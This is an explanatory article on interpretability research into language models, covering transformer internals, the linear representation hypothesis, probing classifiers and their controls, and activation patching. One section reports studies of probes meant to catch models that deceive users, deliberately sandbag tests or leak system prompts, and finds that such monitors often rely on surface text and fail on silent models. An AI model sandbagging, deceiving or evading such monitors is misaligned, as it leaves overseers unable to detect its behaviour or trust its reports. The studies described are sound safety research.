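# What looking inside large language models has taught us about how they work and about intelligence

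## What is inside a language model, and what would count as understanding it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions or even trillions of stored numbers called parameters. A separate algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the parameters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random values and have the network predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. After trillions of attempts, the network writes fluent prose, but its developers have no list of the rules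 it follows.

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside such networks. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict some property of the text from the network's internal numbers. They also change those numbers to see how the output changes, and try to break the network into parts that people can name. Whether these methods lead to understanding depends on what there is to understand, so this section first describes how the networks work.

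### From text to the next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The model splits an input such as "The books on the shelf" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a stored list of numbers, called a vector. A vector of three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a model.

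The vectors, one per token, then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it on, so each position carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the list of numbers at one layer and one word position an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions to the residual stream h:

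h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. The vector at "shelf" starts with no information about "books", yet the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because of "books". Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned tables of numbers to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores each position so far by taking the dot product of that position's key and the query at "shelf" (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products), then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If "books" gets a weight of 0.8, the head's output at "shelf" consists mostly of the value vector from "books". A fourth table brings that output back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at "shelf".

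The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned table to get a longer list of numbers, whose entries are the neurons of that layer. In the original design, it then sets negative entries to zero. A second table shrinks the list back to the vector's length. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "shelf" with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the computation has gone well, "are" has a higher probability than "is". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

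Because the layers only add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of every head and feed-forward block, which makes the network much easier to take apart. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this a little, but for any one input researchers can treat it as roughly a multiplication by a constant.

It also means that anyone who holds the parameters can record every activation on every input, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. But these recordings don't provide a quicker way to find the model's answer to a new prompt than running the model. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the situation to that of a gardener who can water and weed and still wonder "how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

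It is also hard to tell what the obvious parts of a model do. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have found separate clusters of components that do exactly the same job. They have also switched off one part of a model and seen other parts change their behaviour and take over its function. A researcher who removes a part and sees no change in the output may therefore wrongly conclude that the part did nothing.

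### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, features may be the right one. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as the text being a question or being about dogs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in the space of activations. This idea has a forerunner in work on word vectors by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", so roughly the same direction leads from the female word to the male word in both pairs.

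Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the hypothesis precisely. Each feature has a strength z on a given text and a fixed vector a, and the activation is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … over all features. Their example has two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (1, 1). A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 then has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with (1, −1) recovers the cat strength, 5 − 3 = 2, and the dot product with (0, 1) recovers the happy strength, 3. The dot product with the cat vector itself would give 5 instead of 2, because the cat and happy vectors have a nonzero dot product. So the vector to add when pushing the model towards cats, (1, 0), differs from the vector to measure along when detecting them, (1, −1).

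Two dimensions can hold two features without error, but with a third, the readings begin to interfere. Networks may well represent more features than they have neurons despite this interference, by letting the features' directions overlap. This hypothesis is called superposition.

There is a decent argument that features should be directions. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in a single step. The evidence is more mixed than the idea's popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025, and a substantial share of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. They separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version,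 in which some are. The strong version looks false. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two small language models, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the location inside it, the feature and the test texts for each claim. Results do vary with such details. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from countries to their capitals in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but none from companies to their chief executives. Linear maps tended to exist for pairs that often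 appeared together in the training text. Nobody has explained why experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, when the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last one.

### Present, used, explained

In the earlier example, "The books on the shelf", a researcher might want to know whether the model keeps track of the subject being plural. The weakest claim she could establish is that the information is present, meaning that a probe that receives the activation at "shelf" can tell plural subjects from singular ones.

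An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might predict the number of letters in "books" from the same activation, even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. To show that the model uses a piece of information, a researcher needs an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or component. She can shift the activation from plural to singular and check whether "is" becomes more likely than "are". Lee and colleagues define presence and use formally. A feature is linearly present if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance on a stated set of texts. The model uses the feature if replacing the activation with an altered one produces the corresponding change in the output.

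The strongest claim is that researchers know the algorithm. This means knowing which heads carried the plural from "books" to "shelf", why the singular "shelf" did not determine the verb, which later components turned the plural into a preference for "are", and what the same parts would do with "The book and the pen".

Evidence that a model uses a component is easily mistaken for evidence of what algorithm the component carries out. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a component can affect behaviour, contain information that a probe can read and cause reversible damage when researchers switch it off, and still not have the role they assign to it. Only interventions matched to the claimed role can settle whether the component has it. Even famous results tend to explain only part of how a model produces its output. Induction heads are attention heads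 that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that on a strict standard this describes only one component. A full account would also cover how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how attention to the earlier "B" becomes a prediction of "B".

### Marr's levels and the quarrel over the middle one

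Cognitive scientists faced a version of this problem long ago when studying brains. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed that an information-processing system must be explained at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical material that carries out the algorithm. The levels are easy to see in an old hand-written chess program.

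| Level | Hand-written chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved (computational) | Pick the move that leads to a win | Predict the next token |
| Algorithm | Memorised openings, then a search three moves deep with a points value for each piece | Known for a few behaviours |
| Implementation | Code on a processor | Parameters, attention heads, feed-forward neurons |

Analysis at the top level can explain some behavior without looking inside the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but 30 appears more often in text, and a system trained to predict text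 should do better when the right answer is a probable string.

Researchers disagree about where work on model internals belongs in this scheme. Ku and colleagues place neurons and circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out one behaviour) at the level of implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places the same kind of research on the middle level, with one branch for representations and another for algorithms. The second placement seems closer to the aim of this research, which is to learn the procedure by studying the parts.

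Some researchers deny that there is a gap in our understanding of these networks. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that calling them mysterious black boxes is a blunder at best and a sales technique at worst. It argues that people know the networks' structure because they designed it, and also know what the networks are for and which function they approximate. On this view, being unable to predict every output proves little, since pendulums and databases can also behave in ways people don't predict. Yarkoni made a similar complaint in a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, calling the "mysterian" view of neural networks surprising and troubling.

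kripken, a blogger with a background in computer science and neuroscience, answered the preprint in June 2026 by way of Marr. Everything Guest and colleagues list as known sits at the top level or the bottom one. Suppose there is money on a game against the chess program. Knowing that it plays chess does not help, and neither does having its processor on the table; knowing that it searches only three moves ahead does, because a trap that takes four moves will work. Training fixes no such detail in advance. It gives the network examples of right answers and leaves the method open.

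Guest and colleagues also reply that the unknown part is the data the network has compressed. But kripken observes that compression needs a method. A network that scored positions by adding up piece values would be compressing its training games crudely, and that scoring rule is an algorithm. Guest and colleagues are right that ignorance of the middle level doesn't justify awe or guesses about machine consciousness. Their argument that this ignorance doesn't exist is weaker, because it works only if "understanding" means knowing the parts and the purpose. Engineers who need to know when a system will fail usually mean more than that.

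### What an insight into intelligence could be

If researchers recover some of the middle level, they might have explained something about one model, such as why it gave a particular answer or how it handles plurals. Under the practical standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

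A result of that kind can become outdated. Lee and colleagues note that the universe stays the same while physicists gather evidence, whereas language models go out of date within a few years. A regularity that recurs across networks with different designs and training data would be more valuable, but showing one takes a different kind of study.

The most ambitious hope is that studying networks will teach us about minds in general. Sharkey and colleagues ask what new laws about the mechanisms of minds we might discover by studying artificial ones, which researchers can open and alter in ways that biologists cannot with a brain. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, says that a long-term goal of research using networks as models of the brain is to give scientific explanations of intelligent capacities such as recognising objects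 and reasoning about relations. But a mechanism in a network is evidence about people only if people have something like it, and equal performance does not show that they do. Image models, for instance, rely more on texture than people do and may recognise an elephant by its skin rather than its shape.

### From the first probes to a disputed word

Researchers tried to look inside language models long before the present ones existed. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, and tracked how those states changed from one word to the next. Sustained work on language began around 2015 and 2016, when researchers trained the first probes to extract grammatical categories and sentence length from a network's activations. This work flourished until about 2019, though researchers soon began arguing about what a successful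 probe proves. By 2018 the field had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant method, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification. He and several collaborators moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to transformers and described their aim as reverse engineering, like a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Work on induction heads followed in 2022. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Since then, researchers have drawn diagrams of the features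 behind single answers (2025) and described in words what an intermediate state disposes a model to say later (2026).

The newcomers and the older language researchers studied the same objects, often with the same methods, but did not always read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strict meaning covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, and a looser one covers any research that inspects the internals. The other two are social, and refer to work by people from the community that grew up around Olah's programme or, most broadly, to all interpretability research on AI. When the word is used in a social sense, readers learn who wrote a paper but little about what it shows. Barez and colleagues use something near the strict sense, requiring both engagement with a model's internals and causal claims backed by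 interventions. A probe doesn't meet this standard until somebody uses the direction it found to change what the model does.

Interpretability researchers no longer agree on their goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for methods that help monitor and steer models now, whether or not they provide a complete explanation. Leo Gao argued the same year for pursuing the complete causal account, even if that takes great resources.

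## Probing classifiers and what their accuracy shows

The probes that researchers began to train in 2015 and 2016 are still the easiest way to find out whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. A researcher needs only labelled examples and recorded activations, and she doesn't have to alter the model. Interpreting a good score is much harder, because the probe does some learning of its own and can reach high accuracy in ways that have little to do with what the language model has learned.

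### Fitting a probe

To test a model for the plural subject in "The books on the shelf", a researcher collects a few thousand sentence openings like it and labels each as singular or plural. Then she runs them through the model, whose parameters stay fixed, and records the activation at one layer, at the last word of each opening. Each example is now a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, h, with a label attached. To these she fits a linear classifier:

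p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b to make the probability of the correct labels as high as possible. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation extends along it. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the activation was (5, 3) and the direction for detecting cats was (1, −1). With b = −1, w · h + b is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 0.73 that the text is about cats. For a property with many possible labels, such as part of speech, the probe has one row of weights per label and converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

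The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it has not seen. If it gets 95% right, the activations at that layer contain something that separates plural from singular and that a weighted sum can extract. The test sentences should also use different nouns from the training sentences, or the probe may only have learned which label goes with "books". She also fits a new probe at every layer and compares the scores, hoping to see where the information appears. Probe weights can also help locate a concept within a layer. Barez and colleagues describe how Fahim Dalvi and others used them in 2019 to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept.

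### Random labels as a check

English part-of-speech tagging shows why a probe's high accuracy can mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences in which linguists had given each word one of 45 tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer got 97.2% of the tags right. When they replaced ELMo's trained contextual layers with a single untrained layer with random parameters, a linear probe still got 96.3%.

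Most words nearly always have the same part-of-speech tag, so a probe can be accurate by memorising each word's tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task, in which they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these tags from its training text, so a probe can only reproduce them by memorising each word's tag. They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

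| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-neuron probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and can memorise almost any list. Probes of that size were common at the time. Researchers also commonly used dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, to limit memorisation, but in these experiments it often made selectivity slightly worse. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy.

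The results were worse on a harder task, predicting dependency trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased a mouse", "The" depends on "cat", and both "cat" and "mouse" depend on "chased". Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict these links. For the control, they gave each distinct word an arbitrary rule: it always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The 1,000-neuron probe got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones. Because it learned arbitrary links this well, its score on real ones is very weak evidence that ELMo represents syntax.

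Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and several groups had concluded that the first layer represents grammar better. But the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the raw word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify each word and rely on memorization. This alone could produce a half-point difference in accuracy between layers, which many papers of that period would have treated as meaningful.

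Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang later compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material.

Control tasks have their own problem, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe based on prompting the model and found that the probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although it looked like the best in the paper's other tests. Control tasks assume that activations hold nothing relevant to the random tags, but activations do hold the word's identity, which alone determines its random tag. A high control score can therefore mean that the probe memorises well or that the activations make words easy to identify, and the score alone doesn't show which.

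### Whether a strong enough probe can extract anything

Most researchers concluded that probes should be simple, because a simple probe can't learn much by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the question is how much information an activation R contains about a property T, they said, then the right quantity is the mutual information

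I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. The errors of any probe give an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower limit on the information. A better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, a researcher who deliberately weakens her probe just gets a worse measurement, and asking whether the activation contains the structure or the probe learned the task is a false choice.

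They then showed that this definition makes probing nearly pointless. The model computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can't add information, so the activations can't contain more about syntax than the sentence does. They also contain no less, as long as different sentences produce different activations, which is almost certain when the activations are long lists of real numbers. So I(T; R) = I(T; S), where S is the sentence. A perfect probe would measure how much English sentences reveal about English grammar, and would give the same result for any network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not.

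The argument is valid, but I think we should give up its definition of what a probe should measure. A later layer of the network has only a few simple operations to work with, so it can't use information that takes an enormous decoder to recover. A probe should instead measure how easily information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves ended by asking the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

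Their experiments point the same way. They used large probes to compare a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For part of speech, BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it came out behind, even though its activations can't contain less information about part of speech than the fixed vectors do, since a fixed vector depends only on the word and the word can in principle be recovered from the BERT activation. With a finite number of training sentences, a probe can use some forms of the same information more easily than others. For dependency labels, BERT helped in every language. The largest gain was in English, where BERT left 0.45 bits of uncertainty out of 4.48 and fastText left 1.00.

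Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had meanwhile proposed a measure of this ease. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 when p is 0.9. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

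One of their two methods handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first 0.1% without any compression, which costs about 5.5 bits per label when there are 45 tags. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | activations)

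with t₁ labels in the first block and K possible tags. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe becomes good after very few examples and the rest of the message is short. If the probe has to memorise a list, it learns slowly and the message is long, even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov tested message length on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which a probe predicts random tags. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, a large probe got 96.3% of the random tags right and only 93.7% of the real ones. The message needed to transmit the tags, given the vectors, was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. On the first contextual layer, the message was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, or about 0.1 and 0.5 bits per word over roughly 950,000 words. Message length also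 always ranked the first contextual layer ahead of the second, while the probe's accuracy reversed their order between two random seeds. On a larger dataset, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose parameters above the word vectors were random. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, and the messages were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

Description length is a better measure than raw accuracy, and it makes the choice of probe size much less arbitrary. But it can't show that the probe found the property the researcher had in mind. If a particular word accompanies the property in every training example, the probe will learn that word from very few examples, and the description length will be short.

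### Syntax trees and grammatical behaviour

The most admired probe of this period tested a more specific idea than "there is grammar in here somewhere". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the geometry of a model's activations matches the shape of the dependency tree. In "The cat chased a mouse", the path from "cat" to "mouse" has two steps, through "chased", and the path from "The" to "mouse" has three. Their probe is a single table of numbers, B, that multiplies every activation. It should make the squared distance between two words equal to the number of steps between them:

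‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between word i and word j

Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the two sides. The probe's tree for a new sentence is the set of links that connects all the words with the shortest total length. The probe is evaluated by counting how many of these links match the linguists' tree.

The probe recovered 82.5% of the links between words in syntax trees from the 15th layer of the large version of BERT, and 77.0% from ELMo's first contextual layer. It recovered 59.8% from an untrained contextual layer, and linking every word to its neighbour gives 48.9%. Allowing the probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of the 1,024 in the larger models, brought no further gain. The result was striking because neither BERT nor ELMo was given syntax trees during training. The lower score from the untrained layer makes it hard to attribute the result to the probe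 alone.

The result was narrower than many readers assumed. Hewitt and Manning said that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe, which they had designed to test one strict hypothesis about distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with an equally small ordinary parser, and the parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages. Researchers still use and refine the method. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the Polar Probe, a successor that also predicts each link's direction and grammatical type, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores structural probes separately on 42 kinds of grammatical relation.

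In "The books on the shelf are old", "are" is closer to "books" in the tree than to "shelf", so measuring tree distance would help a model choose the right verb form. If models rely on this geometry, those whose trees are easier to read should be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 openly available models, from a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

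The researchers measured the models' grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. To measure how well syntax could be read from the activations, they trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and rescale the activations, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. They chose the layer carefully, subtracted the plain word vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning, and ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences. Then they fitted a straight line across the 32 models to predict the BLiMP score from the probe score.

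The line was nearly flat. For the structural probe, differences in probe score accounted for about 5% of the variation in grammar scores (an adjusted R² of 0.049, with p = 0.117), which is too little to distinguish from chance. For the third probe there was no relation (p = 0.998). Of the 13 kinds of grammatical phenomenon in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, the matching of words such as "herself" to the nouns they refer to, gave a significant result. Agarwal and colleagues treated that single correlation as weak evidence, because a control probe had also predicted a grammar score. They had trained the control to recover distances between fixed word vectors, a task with no syntax in it, yet it predicted BLiMP scores on irregular word forms.

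A comparison across 32 models could miss a real but modest relation, particularly if the models' grammar scores differ little. Two finer comparisons make that explanation less plausible. For four hard sets of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues identified the link that should matter, such as the one between subject and verb, and checked whether the probe found it in the same sentences that the model got right. In three of the four sets, the two agreed only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, roughly as often as two coin flips would. They also compared, within each model, the probe's scores on sentences where the model chose correctly and sentences where it didn't. The expected difference appeared in five or more models in only 8 of the 67 tests.

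A higher probe score for syntax is almost no help in predicting which model will be better at grammar, or which sentences a given model will get right. This doesn't prove that the models lack syntax trees, since they may represent syntax in a form that these probes don't fit. Agarwal and colleagues also made no interventions, covered only English and tested only models far smaller than today's leading ones.

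### Probes that read the evidence off the page

Since then, many researchers have turned from grammar to behaviour. For example, they train probes to detect when a model is deceiving its user, hoping to catch deception that isn't evident from its output. They usually report the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the behaviour than to a random example without it. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

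*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. In such experiments, the text often reveals the behaviour. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, may tell the model to underperform, or the model may state its plan while reasoning. The study removed these tokens before scoring the probes, as researchers already do when they evaluate monitors that only read a model's output. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting.

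It also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89. Silent models are the reason to have a sandbagging probe, because if a model writes that it is going to fail on purpose, a program can catch this from the text without access to the activations. The smallest drop, 8 points, is less damaging, since a probe can lose that much and still be useful.

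Probes for other behaviours have failed in similar ways. *The Illusion of Intent* studied probes for malicious intent in requests to AI agents, which often perform almost perfectly even on datasets they weren't trained on. When the most predictive words were removed, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning the probes scored the benign request higher in nearly every pair of malicious and benign requests. They had learned vocabulary, and the remaining words misled them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested the claim that models represent whether they are being evaluated, for which probes were a main source of evidence. Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, and when the study varied layout and genre separately, the probes responded mostly to layout and failed on free-form prompts.

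These particular probes failed, but a model could well represent malicious intent somewhere in its activations even if the probe learned to detect a few words that gave the answer away in its training data. *The Illusion of Intent* therefore introduces a set of harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary and differ only in intent. A probe can't use vocabulary to tell these prompts apart, so a high score on them would be much stronger evidence that the model represents intent.

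### When a probe is the right tool

A careful probing study rules out simpler explanations for a probe's accuracy one at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on two kinds of false label. For the first, they gave all states at the same position a shared random label. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so position could not help tell those states apart. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on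 Qwen 2.5 7B.

A result like that shows that a linear probe on those activations can separate the two groups using something other than position, on texts like the ones tested. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. A failed probe shows even less, because the information could be present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, or the training set could be too small.

For some purposes, a probe is useful even if no one knows why it works, as long as it stays accurate on the inputs it receives in deployment. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) trained linear probes to predict, before a model starts its response, whether it will reveal its confidential system prompt. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every model tested, including on system prompts and attacks not seen in training. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer rests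 mainly on the prompt or on what the model stored in training. This distinction matters because errors from the two sources need different remedies.

A good AUROC can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose a leak detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in a thousand is an attack. Out of 10,000 prompts, it will flag 9 attacks and 999 harmless prompts. Such a detector may be fine for choosing which conversations get a second check that uses more compute, but useless for blocking them automatically.

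In research on mechanisms, a probe is most useful at the beginning, when researchers can use it to find a layer and a direction to target with an intervention.

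## Interventions that test whether a representation is used

Once a probe has found a direction, a researcher can erase it and see what the model can no longer do. In the earlier example, the activation was (5, 3), and its dot product with the cat-detecting direction (1, −1) gave a cat strength of 2. Subtracting the part of the activation along (1, −1) leaves (4, 4), and the cat reading drops to 4 − 4 = 0. If the model now stops mentioning cats, it was relying on something along that direction. But the happiness reading, the second entry, has also risen from 3 to 4. Because an erasure can damage more than its target, a drop in performance is weak evidence that the model was using the target unless the researcher also runs controls.

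### Erasing what a probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which of the properties that probes find in BERT matter to its predictions. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe could beat always guessing the most common label. They then passed the stripped activations to the last step of BERT, which predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

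With intact activations, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The figure is so high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
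| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing part of speech damaged BERT's word predictions far more than the random control did, which is good evidence that BERT's last step uses part of speech. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from erasure (p = 0.871).

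Erasing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy the most, but it provides the weakest evidence that BERT uses them, because the erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on words hidden from BERT, as in its training, accuracy fell to 4.67% with both procedures.

Amnesic probing can also miss a property that the model uses. A linear probe may not detect all the information about the property, so erasing what it detects can leave some in place. And because this experiment altered only the last layer, BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

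### Copying activations between runs

Researchers can also ablate a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. The average is usually better, because later layers may depend on the head's typical output. Either way, ablation removes several kinds of information at once. A head that matters for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" may carry information about the language, the need for a place name or which landmark the sentence mentions.

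For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They also run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in". Then they repeat the corrupted run, but replace one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. To find components that carry information about the language, they would instead use an Italian version of the clean prompt as the corrupted prompt.

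The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect of a patch like this:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

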